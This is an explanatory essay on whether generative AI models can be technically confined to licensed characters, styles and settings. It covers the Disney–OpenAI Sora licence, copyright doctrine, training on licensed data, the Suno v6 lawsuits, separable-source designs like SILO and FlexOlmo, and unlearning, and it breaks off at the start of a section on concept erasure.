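# Can a generative AI model be technically confined to licensed styles and settings?

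## What confinement to licensed content would mean

Generative AI models produce text, images, video or music on request. They learn to do this from very large collections of existing works, many of them under copyright, and copyright owners have responded with both lawsuits and licences. These licences name what a service may generate, for example certain characters and their fictional worlds or a record label's catalogue, and do not cover other owners' property. The result is a scope constraint, a rule that a model's output must stay within a stated range of content. Signing the contract creates the obligation, but whether engineers can build a system that meets it, and whether anyone outside the company could check, are separate and harder questions.

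### The Disney and OpenAI licence

On December 11, 2025, the Walt Disney Company and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement covering OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and the image generator in ChatGPT. Disney said the licence covered more than 200 animated, masked and creature characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and "iconic environments". The characters included Mickey Mouse, Simba, Stitch and Baymax, as well as animated or illustrated versions of Darth Vader and Han Solo. The agreement excluded performers' likenesses and voices, so the licence for Han Solo did not cover Harrison Ford's face.

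The deal also limited what the characters could do. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists sex, drugs, alcohol and crossovers with other companies' characters among the exclusions. *From Template to Cautionary Tale*, by the lawyers Cherlow and Shraga (2026), adds that Disney kept approval rights and the power to have clips taken down.

Accounts differ on whether the deal allowed OpenAI to train its models on Disney's property. The lawyers Cherlow and Shraga write that it explicitly barred such training, which let Disney go on arguing in court that unlicensed training is unlawful. The DeepLearning.AI article describes the deal as letting OpenAI train Sora to depict Disney's characters. Disney's announcement does not mention training. Cherlow and Shraga's account fits Disney's litigation better, but the companies never published the full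 terms.

The licence never took effect. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said that it would discontinue Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Lang (2026) reported in *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* that the companies had not finalised the agreement and that no money had changed hands. Users never got access to the characters under the deal, so nobody has seen how well its limits would have worked. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that OpenAI might bring the generator back.

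Sora would have combined public access with generation, and Disney's next two arrangements each kept only one of these. Its August 2026 deal with TikTok is open to the public, but creators work with existing Disney footage and generate nothing from text prompts. Its work with the software company Adobe involves generation, but only for Disney's own theme-park designers. Axios' *Disney puts Adobe's AI to work in its parks* (2026) presents that project as a sign that Disney will use generative AI where it can control what happens to its property. A wider Adobe partnership followed in November, with models trained on "character attributes, environments and visual styles", according to Manfredi's *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (2026).

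### How a model learns and generates

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the network does its task well. A language model's task is to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To write, the model gives every possible next piece a probability, the software picks one piece, and the process repeats.

Most image and video generators work by diffusion, which Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* explains in connection with the studios' lawsuits against the image generator Midjourney. Training adds random noise to a picture until the picture is almost gone, and the network learns to remove the noise step by step. Over millions of pictures, it learns how shapes, colours and patterns form recognisable things. The finished model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, which is why one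 prompt can produce several similar but distinct images. Some music generators predict the next fragment of encoded sound, and others remove noise from a compressed recording.

The prompt steers this process through an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image, text or sound so that similar items lie close together. The embedding of "Stitch" tends to lie near that of "small blue alien with huge ears", because captions and pictures in the training data link the two. Removing a character's name from a prompt therefore may not stop the model from producing the character. *Uncertain Boundaries* (Amon, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of copyright and generative AI, notes that image models often produce protected characters from a description alone.

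Developers usually train a general model first and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Adobe (2026) describes the theme-park model as built on the designers' own catalogue and "deeply tuned" to the look of each franchise. This sort of fine-tuning makes a model better at Disney characters but does not reliably remove what it learned before.

A model has memorised a training work when it has stored the work in a way that lets it reproduce the work closely. Courts have disagreed about whether a memorised work is a copy inside the model. Amon and colleagues point out that most research covers only word-for-word or near-exact copying, and that subtler copying is harder to measure. This matters for licences because a model may learn a character such as Stitch from many pictures without memorising any one of them. If it then draws Stitch on a bicycle, in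 a pose no artist ever drew, a test for duplicates would not flag the image.

A promise that a model cannot produce something is much stronger than a promise that a service will not, because the service adds prompts, filters, accounts and rules around the model. If a service's filter refuses every request containing the word "Batman", the model underneath may still be able to draw him. Anyone who reaches that model by another route, such as a second product without the filter, could then generate the character.

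### Three claims that sound alike

Axios and Manfredi both use the phrase "commercially safe" when describing Adobe's technology. The phrase can cover at least three claims. The training claim is that the developer had a licence for every work the model was trained on. The scope claim is that a given output shows only what the licence permits. The origin claim is that nothing in the output derives from unlicensed works.

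Suppose a studio lets a developer train on its entire archive but licenses only 200 characters for public use. If a user obtains a clip of any other character in the archive, the scope claim fails, even though the training claim holds for everything the model makes.

According to Cherlow and Shraga, the Disney agreement did the opposite, permitting outputs but not training. A Sora clip of Simba would have been in scope regardless of what Sora was trained on. Sora would still have needed some way to draw Simba well. OpenAI could have supplied reference pictures with each prompt, so that the model needed no training on them. Or the model might already have learned Simba from pictures gathered without permission, in which case the scope claim would have been true but the training claim false.

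The origin claim can fail even when the scope claim holds. For example, a clip might show Simba and nothing else recognisable, but set him in grassland whose look the model learned from an unlicensed illustrator's work. The origin claim can also fail when the training claim holds, because users supply material of their own. In *Alcon v. Tesla*, a pending American case, the owner of the film *Blade Runner 2049* alleges that Elon Musk and Tesla fed a still from the film into an image generator. If so, the output drew on the film, and would have done so even if the generator had been trained only on licensed pictures. Conversely, the scope claim can fail without any unlicensed picture contributing to the output. A model with no Batman in its training data may still draw something very like him if a user describes him closely enough.

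Each claim also needs its own evidence. Records of the training data are evidence about the training claim, and a person can judge the scope claim by looking at the output. The origin claim is about cause and effect, so it depends on what the model would have produced without ever having access to a certain work. Neither the output nor the data records show that directly.

### What copyright protects

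Copyright protects the expression in a work, meaning its concrete form, but not its ideas. Style, character and setting differ in how close they are to protected expression.

Style is the manner shared by many works of an artist or school, apart from what any one work depicts. Copyright generally does not protect it. DLA Piper's *Can AI-generated content infringe pre-existing copyright works?* (2026), a law firm's review of the United Kingdom, the European Union and China, explains that an artist will find infringement hard to prove unless the output is substantially similar to a particular work. American law makes the same distinction between expression and idea. An artist may still have a claim in trade mark law, or in passing off if a seller presents the imitation as the artist's own work. A request for a style can also produce an image too close to an existing painting.

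A character is a fictional figure that audiences recognise from one work to the next by its looks, name and traits. Copyright strongly protects distinctive characters. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, called cartoon characters "the toughest problem for AI companies" and said that an image of Darth Vader is likely to infringe (Miller, 2025, *Hollywood studios join copyright battles against GenAI by suing Midjourney*). Lemley represents the image-model developer Stability AI, so he has no reason to exaggerate the problem. According to DLA Piper, Chinese courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou have already ruled against AI services whose models produced Ultraman, a Japanese superhero.

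A setting is made up of the places, costumes, props, vehicles and rules that make a fictional world recognisable. The law is least settled here. The leading American ruling on a piece of a setting is *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015). Mark Towle built and sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile as it appeared in the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, and he argued that copyright did not protect the car. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Batmobile was protected as a character. To qualify, an object must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, have consistent traits that make it recognisable wherever it appears (even if its exact look changes), and be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression. The Batmobile qualified as a bat-themed, gadget-filled crime-fighting car with a famous name. In 2025 the same court refused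 this protection to "Eleanor", the Ford Mustang in the *Gone in 60 Seconds* films, because it lacked such traits.

The *Towle* test is hard to build into a filter because it protects the Batmobile's traits across different versions of the car. A filter that compared outputs with one reference photograph would miss a Batmobile that no film has yet shown. The test also does not clearly extend to places, because a fictional city has physical qualities but may not have traits in the way a character does. Anyone may use features that every work in a genre shares, but particular drawings or film shots of the city are protected separately as pictures.

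*Alcon v. Tesla* may eventually clarify whether copyright protects a setting. Musk showed an AI-generated image for 11 seconds at a Tesla event in October 2024, after Alcon had refused permission to use *Blade Runner 2049*. Reason's *Judge Lets Blade Runner 2049 Copyright Suit Against Elon Musk and Tesla* (2026) reports his defence that the 12 shared elements Alcon lists, including a post-apocalyptic setting, are only general ideas. The judge let the case proceed without deciding whether the image is substantially similar to a still from the film. He relied instead on the allegation that someone had copied the still itself while making the image, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Alcon also alleges that car brands bid against one another to be associated with the film, so there may be a market for a setting even where its copyright is doubtful.

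A contract does not have to follow any of these lines. Two companies can agree that a service will imitate no living painter, although copyright would usually allow it. They can also agree that certain characters will never age or die on screen, a condition that Cherlow and Shraga think Disney might have wanted. Such a promise binds the parties who made it but gives the painter no new right against anyone else. The service also has to enforce a rule that copyright law does not define.

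### Five requests

A hypothetical video service has a licence covering 200 characters and their worlds, including Stitch and Baymax. The contract also allows generic material that nobody owns, such as weather, trees and passers-by. It forbids other owners' recognisable characters and settings, and imitation of living artists without their consent.

If a user asks for a clip of Stitch surfing, the service should make it, since Stitch is on the licensed list and a beach is a generic setting. The service still has to check the result, because the model might add another company's character.

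The next request is for Batman, by name, on a rooftop. The service should refuse because Batman belongs to another owner, and both the licence and copyright bar the image. This is the easiest of the five decisions to automate, since the name is in the prompt.

Another user asks for a brooding vigilante in a black cape and a mask with pointed ears, without naming a character. If the clip shows Batman, the service should withhold it, for the same reasons as before. If the clip shows a new vigilante whom no audience would mistake for Batman or any other existing character, the service may release it. Because the prompt is the same in both cases, a system that checks only prompts will get one of them wrong.

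The model should also refuse a request for a harbour at dusk in the style of a living painter named in the prompt, but for a different reason. Copyright would probably permit the picture as long as it didn't closely resemble any particular painting, but the licence forbids it. If the licence had no terms about style, the model should fulfil the request.

Last, someone asks for a neon city in the rain. The service should make it, because anyone may use neon, rain and tall buildings. But the clip would be forbidden if it reproduced the recognisable design of a city from an unlicensed film. It could also resemble San Fransokyo, the neon-lit city where Baymax lives, which the licence covers. The same prompt could therefore produce a generic clip, a licensed one and a forbidden one.

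### Allow-lists and block-lists

An allow-list permits only what it names, unlike a block-list, which permits anything it doesn't name. The invented licence is an allow-list that also permits generic material, and most of the difficulty comes from combining the list with that exception.

Enforcing a block-list is laborious but well defined, because the list, however long, is finite and every item on it has examples. Engineers collect examples of each forbidden item *b* and compute a similarity score *s*(*x*, *b*) between the output *x* and each item. The system rejects *x* if any score passes a threshold.

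To enforce an allow-list, the system has to break a clip into elements and establish that each one belongs either to a licensed world or to nobody. Finding Stitch in a clip shows that it contains something licensed, but not whether the figure beside him, the car behind them or the skyline is allowed. To be sure that a skyline belongs to nobody, the system would have to compare it with every skyline that belongs to somebody, including those in films released last week, so the allow-list would in effect require a block-list that never stops growing.

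A developer could drop the allowance for generic content, but then the service could not draw ordinary things such as rain. It could replace free prompts with menus of licensed characters and places. This would make requests easy to police, but users could no longer ask for whatever they like, and the model may still fill in an unlicensed background. Or the developer could have the system refuse anything it does not recognise. That policy is cautious about other owners' rights, but it would also block a creature that a child has just made up, because the system cannot distinguish it from an unlicensed character missing from its records.

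In practice, a developer who has agreed to an allow-list of licensed content is likely to enforce a block-list of prohibited content instead. DLA Piper recommends filters that block known names, characters and trade marks, and concedes that nobody can foresee every way a model might infringe. The defendant in the Guangzhou Ultraman case had filtering measures, but the court found that they were not entirely effective and held the company liable.

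## Training a model only on licensed works

A filter has to recognise unlicensed material after a model has produced it. Developers can instead try to keep such material away from the model from the start, by training only on works they have permission to use. The reasoning behind this approach has three steps:

1. The model saw only licensed works in training.
2. A model can produce only what it saw in training.
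3. Therefore everything the model produces is licensed.

Developers struggle to establish that a model was trained only on licensed works, and experiments contradict the idea that a model can produce only what was in its training data. Even a developer who proved the training claim could not rely on it to establish the scope and origin claims without inspecting outputs.

### Models built on licensed and open collections

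The best-known commercial example is Firefly, a family of image generators that Adobe launched in 2023. Adobe trained the first version on its own stock-picture library, Adobe Stock, along with openly licensed works and works whose copyright had expired. Adobe has made the three-step argument to customers, telling them that it "had the right to train on the data in our model" and that this makes the outputs "100% commercially safe". Adobe has since been adding other companies' models to Firefly, as Creative Bloq's *Adobe Firefly was supposed to be the safe AI option* noted, and its statement about its own training data does not cover those models.

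In September 2023, the picture agency Getty Images released an image generator built with the chipmaker Nvidia. Getty trained it on its "creative" library of pictures made for advertising and design, and left out its news photographs. This excluded most pictures of celebrities, films and public events.

Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues also tested whether there is enough open material to train on in *CommonCanvas* (2023). They gathered about 70 million images released under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions, and trained several diffusion models on them. In a human evaluation, the largest performed comparably to Stable Diffusion 2, a widely used open model, although its training set was less than 3% of the size of the web collection behind that model. Given prompts related to Disney films, Stable Diffusion 2 drew a recognisable Elsa from *Frozen*,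 but CommonCanvas did not. So leaving a character out of the training data makes a difference, at least when the user supplies little more than a name.

For text, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile*, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed writing from 30 sources. They trained two seven-billion-parameter language models on it, and these performed about as well as the same-size versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. The result shows that such text can support a competent small model, but not that a developer could match the best current models this way.

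### How unlicensed material gets in

A photographer can license a photograph but not necessarily everything in it. A picture of a child in a Batman costume, for example, includes a character that someone else owns. Pictures of toys, posters, murals and fan art can raise the same problem. A model trained on enough of these pictures can learn the character even though the developer holds a valid licence for each file. Stock libraries screen for logos and recognisable characters, but in a collection of many millions of pictures, even a low error rate can let many through.

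Licence labels can also be wrong. Someone might upload a studio's drawing to a photo-sharing site and mark it as free to use, and a developer might then collect it in good faith. Kandpal and colleagues call this "license laundering". They tried to limit it by choosing sources whose licence information they could trust, and left out many collections that larger projects use.

Licensed training data can also include images made by other AI models. Bloomberg's *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024) reported that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney. Contributors had uploaded them to Adobe Stock. Adobe answered that its moderators check every submission for trade marks, recognisable characters and artists' names. Moderators can check what an image shows but not what Midjourney learned from, so a harmless-looking landscape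 may pass on the style of a painter who never licensed anything to Adobe.

Developers also reuse components that others have trained. Creative Commons pictures rarely come with good captions, so Gokaslan and colleagues captioned the open pictures for CommonCanvas with an existing model trained on unlicensed web images. The first versions of Stable Diffusion turned prompts into embeddings with a text encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. A developer could replace every training picture and still inherit associations between names and looks from a component like this.

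"Trained only on licensed works" may mean that the developer had a licence for each file. A stricter reading also requires permission for everything depicted in the files, and an even stricter one also covers every model that helped to make the files, captions or components. A current court case about music depends on this last reading.

### Suno v6

Suno runs a service that generates songs from written prompts. It built its early models without licences from the major record labels, and in June 2024 the labels sued it in Boston. Warner Music Group settled in November 2025, and Suno promised to release licensed models the following year. Suno then made deals with the music company BMG and with Believe, which distributes music by independent artists.

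Suno launched its v6 family of models on September 9, 2026, and said it would retire the older ones the same day. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026) quotes the chief product officer, Jack Brody, as saying that Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch, from the ground up". He said the training data included nothing from Universal or Sony, the two major labels that had not settled. He described it as a combination of data licensed from partners and "user data", together with what the team had learned about users' tastes and its own technical advances. Suno then explained that "user data" meant users' preferences, not audio they had uploaded. Suno makes two versions of each song and records signals about which one the user liked better.

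Universal and Sony sued Suno again on September 18. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), the new complaint lists 60,202 recordings, which the labels say they identified after gaining access to Suno's training data in the first case. The 2024 complaint named only 560, as examples. The labels allege that Suno copied the recordings to train its models and took many of them from YouTube by bypassing the site's download protection. Suno admitted in a September 1 court filing that it had obtained audio from YouTube for training, but it contests the labels' right to sue over how it did so.

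Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, reports that the labels accuse Suno of building v6 by knowledge distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs so that it reproduces the existing model's behaviour. Suppose an older Suno model had learned from a Universal recording, and the new model trained on thousands of songs generated by the older one. A search of the new training set would find no Universal recordings, but the new model would still pick up some of what the older model had learned from them. The labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". At the legal maximum of $150,000 per recording, damages could reach about $9 billion.

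Suno denies the accusation, but accounts of v6's training data differ. Schwarzkopp writes that Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said in a podcast that v6 builds on its predecessors' outputs as well as on experience and user data. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) summarises the company's position as training on licensed content, users' creations and its own work. If "users' creations" means songs that people generated with older versions of Suno, that is very close to what the labels allege. If Suno used only users' preferences between songs, the link to the older models is weaker, because a click that favours one song over another carries far too little information to store a recording. But a model can't learn much from the click without also processing the two songs, so if an older model made them, its outputs played some part in training,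 though how large a part depends on how Suno used them.

No court had ruled on the distillation claim by the end of November 2026. Suno lost a copyright case in Munich on July 31 to GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, but that was before v6 launched.

A separate lawsuit raises the question of whether a record label could have licensed everything Suno needed. On August 31, the songwriters Jason Isbell and David Lowery and two other artists filed a proposed class action arguing that Suno exploits artists' names and identities. The case does not depend on copyright infringement, according to Stereogum's *Jason Isbell, David Lowery, & More Sue Suno* (2026). Klein (2026) reported in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* that Suno asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that using an artist's name to describe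 a style is protected speech.

The artists filed an amended complaint on November 24 that added 16 plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estate of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) describes claims under the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, which protect a person's name, image and likeness, and under an Illinois law on biometric data such as voiceprints. The plaintiffs say that a label's licence for a recording does not include the singer's identity. They also allege that v6 still accepts their names as prompts, and that "Franz Nicolay" produced accordion-led folk-punk while "Willie Colón" produced salsa with trombones and lyrics containing his name, spelled with the accent.

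Suno replies that its current models turn an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics and do not allow direct imitation. This is partly compatible with the artists' account. If the system converts "Franz Nicolay" into something like "folk-punk with accordion", the user will get such a song whether or not v6 trained on a Nicolay recording. The alleged outputs are therefore weak evidence about the training data, but better evidence that the system still links names to styles, which is what the artists object to. The judge denied Suno's motion in light of the amendment, a day after it was filed. Houghton reports no ruling on whether the claims are sound.

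The Isbell case shows another weakness in the three-step argument. Even if Suno licensed every recording from the company that owns it, "licensed" in the conclusion would cover only the rights that company could grant.

### Imitation without training examples

Even if a developer solved all of these problems and built a training set with nothing unlicensed in it by any definition, the model could still produce things that were not in the set. Generative models are useful because they combine what they have learned in new ways, and a model that has seen bats, capes and masks separately can put them together.

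In *Opt-In Art* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested whether a model must be trained on many paintings to learn a painter's style. They took about 11 million photographs that Meta had released for other research and filtered out those that seemed to contain paintings, drawings or other graphic art. They trained an image generator, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on the remaining photographs, then trained an adapter for it on a small sample of one artist's work.

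The adapter uses a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the adapted model uses

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as *W*. For a *W* with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, *B* might have only four columns and *A* only four rows. Training then adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million, which is why a few pictures and an ordinary graphics card can be enough.

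After this step, the photograph-only model imitated the artists about as well as leading models trained on huge collections full of art, according to both automatic measures and people who compared the images. Ren and colleagues also estimated that ordinary photographs had contributed to the results along with the paintings. This is plausible because a model can learn about boats, water and light from a photograph of a harbour, so the adapter has to learn only how the painter changes them.

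The filtering was probably imperfect, because street photographs contain posters and murals. But a few stray murals could hardly explain how the model learned the styles of particular artists, and the comparison between the models doesn't depend on removing all art. The paper's title suggests that developers could build good art generators using only the work of artists who opt in. The experiment also counts against confinement, because if a model trained without art can pick up a style from a handful of pictures, then leaving an artist out of the training data offers little protection against a user who has a handful of that artist's pictures.

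*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024), by Verma and colleagues, approaches the matter from the other side. It asks how many pictures of a person, or by an artist, must be in the original training data before the model can imitate them from a name alone. The direct way to find out would be to train many models with different numbers of pictures, which would be extremely expensive. Verma and colleagues instead used three existing versions of Stable Diffusion, whose training data researchers could search:

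1. They chose many people and artists, some famous and some obscure, and estimated how many training images there were for each.
2. They prompted the models for each name and compared the results with real images, using embeddings, to get an imitation score.
3. They sorted the names by number of training images and looked for the point at which the scores jumped.

The imitation threshold, the number of training images a model needs before it can imitate a person's face or an artist's style, was a few hundred, starting from about 200. It varied with the model and between faces and styles. When there were few training images, face scores were close to 0, while style scores were around 0.2, probably because any two paintings resemble each other somewhat. Both scores rose with the number of images.

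The method assumes that people and artists differ mainly in how many training images they have. If some faces are easier to learn, or if famous artists also have cleaner captions, the true threshold for a given name could be higher or lower than estimated. The figures are best treated as rough estimates for models of that generation.

That scale makes small leaks look more serious. In a licensed library of 100 million pictures, a screening process that misses one picture in 100,000 lets through 1,000. The model may not learn any character well if those pictures are spread over many characters, but if most show the same popular superhero, they exceed the threshold several times over. Characters that appear on the most T-shirts and lunch boxes are the most likely to get past screening in large numbers, and their rights holders are among the most likely to sue.

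The few examples in *Opt-In Art* were used for fine-tuning, while the few hundred in the threshold study were part of general training, which explains the difference in number. During general training, 200 pictures by one artist are scattered among hundreds of millions of others, and the model has to connect them with a name. During fine-tuning, the model trains repeatedly on that artist's pictures alone. A developer can therefore keep the number of an artist's pictures below the threshold, and a user can still fine-tune the model to imitate that artist's style in an afternoon.

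### What users bring with them

Users can supply material missing from the training data in several ways, some of which need no further training. Many image services accept a reference picture, convert it into an embedding and use that to steer the generator, much as they do with a written prompt. The output can then include a character that was not in the training data. Music services have an equivalent. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that v6 accepts audio, images and video as well as text. A user could therefore upload a song from an unlicensed catalogue that the model had never trained on, and Suno would need to check uploads to prevent this.

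Fine-tuning gives users more control but takes more effort. If a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can train an adapter on any pictures and share it. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can refuse to fine-tune it or can inspect the pictures first. Inspection has the same recognition problem as the allow-list, because somebody has to work out who owns what the pictures show.

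A written description is the hardest route to close because a generator has little use if it can't accept prompts. A paragraph can specify a costume, a colour scheme and the layout of a fictional city quite precisely, but it would be a poor way to convey a particular singer's voice. Models that follow long instructions more faithfully will come closer to reproducing a character absent from their training data.

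Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) developed this point into a general argument in *UnUnlearning*. They were writing about unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, but their argument applies equally to a model that never had the data. Even if a developer has completely removed the forbidden knowledge from a model, somebody can supply it in the prompt, either directly or by explaining it in terms of things the model still knows. Capable language models can learn from the text in a prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning, so the model can then use the knowledge as though it had learned it in training. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and conclude that developers still need to filter inputs and outputs, however well they control training.

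Suppose a language model's training data did not include a certain fantasy novel. A user pastes in three chapters and asks for a fourth. The model can write about the novel's hero, his sword and his city because they are in the prompt. The new chapter may infringe the novelist's copyright even though the training data contained no unlicensed text.

*UnUnlearning* is a conceptual paper and does not measure how often this succeeds. If anything, its argument is stronger for licensed content than for the hazardous information that often motivates unlearning. The user needs to have the material already, so the model gives away little that was secret. This weakens the argument somewhat for dangerous knowledge but much less for copyright, because everyone who has watched *The Dark Knight* knows what Batman looks like, and his owner objects to new pictures of him, not to the public's knowledge of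 him.

Licensed training still lowers the chance that a model reproduces an unlicensed work by accident. A model trained without any Batman material, for example, is less likely to draw him when a user asks for a vigilante on a rooftop. A rights holder may also care a great deal who supplied the unlicensed material, and a court might too. But licensed training does much less to stop a user who wants an unlicensed work.

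### Keeping sources separable

Licences can end, and the agreement between Disney and OpenAI ended before it took effect. A developer that has trained a single set of parameters on thousands of catalogues cannot simply remove one of them. Researchers have therefore designed language models that keep some sources in separate parts, which the developer can switch off when permission ends.

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) proposed one such design in *SILO Language Models*. They put low-risk text into the model's parameters and higher-risk text into a separate store, which the model consults only while it writes. One version works as follows:

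1. The developer trains a language model only on public-domain and permissively licensed text. Min and colleagues trained one with 1.3 billion parameters on a collection they built for the purpose, the Open License Corpus.
2. The developer runs the restricted texts through the finished model. For each position in a text, the store records an embedding of the preceding passage together with the word that came next. The model's parameters do not change.
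3. When the model writes, the system embeds the passage so far and finds the stored passages closest to it. The words that followed those passages receive votes, with closer passages counting for more.
4. The system mixes the votes with the model's own prediction.

In symbols, the probability of the next word *y* after a passage *x* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = (1 − *λ*) *p*<sub>model</sub>(*y* | *x*) + *λ* *p*<sub>store</sub>(*y* | *x*)

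where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the store counts. Suppose the model has written "the young wizard raised his". On its own it might favour "hand". If the store contains a series of novels about wizards, many of the closest passages will continue with "wand", and the mixture moves towards that word. To remove the novels, the developer deletes their entries, and they stop contributing from the next word onwards.

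Min and colleagues compared SILO with a similar-sized model trained on the Pile, a large collection that includes copyrighted books and web text. Without the store, SILO predicted text poorly in areas that the open corpus hardly covered, such as news. With the store, it closed about 90% of the gap with the Pile model on average. Searching such a large store at every word takes extra time and memory.

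The design also helps with the origin claim, because a developer can generate once with a stored work's entries and once without them, then compare the results. But this comparison covers only the store. If the open corpus contains a review that quotes the deleted novel at length, the quotation stays in the model's parameters. A user could also paste a chapter into the prompt.

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, puts restricted material into removable parameters instead. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built it as a mixture of experts, a network in which several sub-networks, the "experts", sit side by side and a component called the router decides which of them handle each piece of text. In an ordinary mixture of experts, the developer trains all of the experts together on all of the data. In FlexOlmo, the owners of the data train them separately:

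1. The developer trains a model on public data, freezes it and gives every data owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a new expert beside the frozen public one and trains only the new expert, on its own computers and data. Since every expert learns to work with the same frozen model, they fit together later although they have never trained together.
3. Each owner also supplies an embedding that summarises its data, which the router uses to recognise text that suits that owner's expert.
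4. The developer combines the experts into one model. If an owner withdraws, the developer removes its expert and the matching part of the router, and no retraining is necessary.

The researchers tested models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks, using seven specialised data sets to stand in for private collections. Adding the separately trained experts gave an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. The combined model also did better than an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, so keeping the sources apart did not reduce quality in this comparison. It did make the model larger to run. The biggest version used about 20 billion parameters for each piece of text, far more than the public model alone.

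In principle, a record label could contribute an expert under a three-year licence and withdraw it when the licence ends. But if the public data also contains the label's lyrics, or another owner's expert was trained on them, switching off the label's expert won't remove what the rest of the model learned from those copies. SILO and FlexOlmo are also language models tested on text, so their results don't show whether a film's visual style would stay inside one expert while a general image model supplied the rest of the picture.

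### Custom models for one rights holder

Image companies already sell something that looks similar. Adobe's Firefly Custom Models service stores what it learns from a customer's pictures as "delta weights", which are changes to the base Firefly model's parameters. According to Adobe, the service combines these with the base model each time it generates an image. Removing the delta weights leaves only the base model.

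Disney's November 2026 partnership with Adobe uses a more extensive service, Firefly Foundry. According to Adobe, Disney's theme-park designers already have one model that turns a rough sketch into finished concept art and another that generates pictures true to a particular franchise. Adobe says the first projects with Disney's film studios will be custom models for post-production and visual effects.

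These models are built on existing ones. In *Adobe Foundry wants to rebuild Firefly for your brand* (VentureBeat), Hannah Elsakr, who runs the business at Adobe, says that the company retrains its own Firefly models with the customer's intellectual property, keeps that property separate and never adds it to the base model. SiliconANGLE (2025) likewise describes "deep tuning" as integrating a customer's images, videos and shot styles into the base models. This separation should keep Disney's characters, such as Stitch, out of other customers' versions of Firefly, but it doesn't keep other companies' characters out of Disney's. Disney's version starts with everything Firefly learned from stock pictures, including any fan art, merchandise and Midjourney images that got past the moderators.

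Disney needs Firefly's general knowledge because a model trained only on Disney's archive might know less about ordinary parts of a theme park, such as car parks, than about castles. But that knowledge also means that a Disney model built on Firefly is not confined to Disney's worlds, and nothing in Adobe's descriptions suggests that deep tuning removes other companies' characters.

This may hardly matter for the theme-park designers, because they work for the company that owns the characters, they have little reason to ask for Batman, and other people will see a design long before anyone builds it. A public service has none of these safeguards. If its developer starts from a general model and wants to keep users within a licence, the developer has to find a way to remove what the model has already learned.

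## Removing styles and characters from a trained model

The surest way to remove a work's influence from a model is to retrain it without that work. Retraining a large model after every complaint is too expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to edit a finished model. Whether an edit succeeds depends on what the developer is trying to remove.

### Removing works, abilities or outputs

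A developer who promises to remove Batman from a model could mean that certain pictures of him no longer influence the model, that it can no longer draw him, or only that it does not draw him when users ask.

Researchers call the removal of particular works' influence exact unlearning, and it has a precise definition. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the training data and *F* the works to forget. The new model must be statistically indistinguishable from

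*A*(*D* without *F*)

which is what the procedure would have produced if it had never used those works. The definition is statistical because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Retraining from scratch meets it automatically. A developer can lower the cost by training separate parts of a model on separate slices of the data and retraining only the part that used a deleted work. FlexOlmo's removable experts serve the same purpose. But the developer has to design the model this way from the start. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that nobody can convert an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B afterwards.

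Exact unlearning also doesn't guarantee that a character will stay out of the outputs, for example because photographs of fans in costume remain in the training data. A developer could remove Spider-Man more reliably by deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue, but this would also remove much that nobody objected to. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, the model trained on Creative Commons pictures. Its only training images of Mickey Mouse were personal photographs, yet it could produce images resembling him.

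Removing an ability has no equivalent definition, because no list of files can specify Batman the way one can specify *F*. Most methods for generative models instead aim to make an output less likely, including concept erasure, which is unlearning aimed at a named style, character or object in an image model. Researchers usually judge concept erasure by prompting the edited model and checking whether the concept appears. That test can't distinguish a model that has lost an ability from one that still has it but no longer uses it for those prompts.

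### Training a model away from a concept

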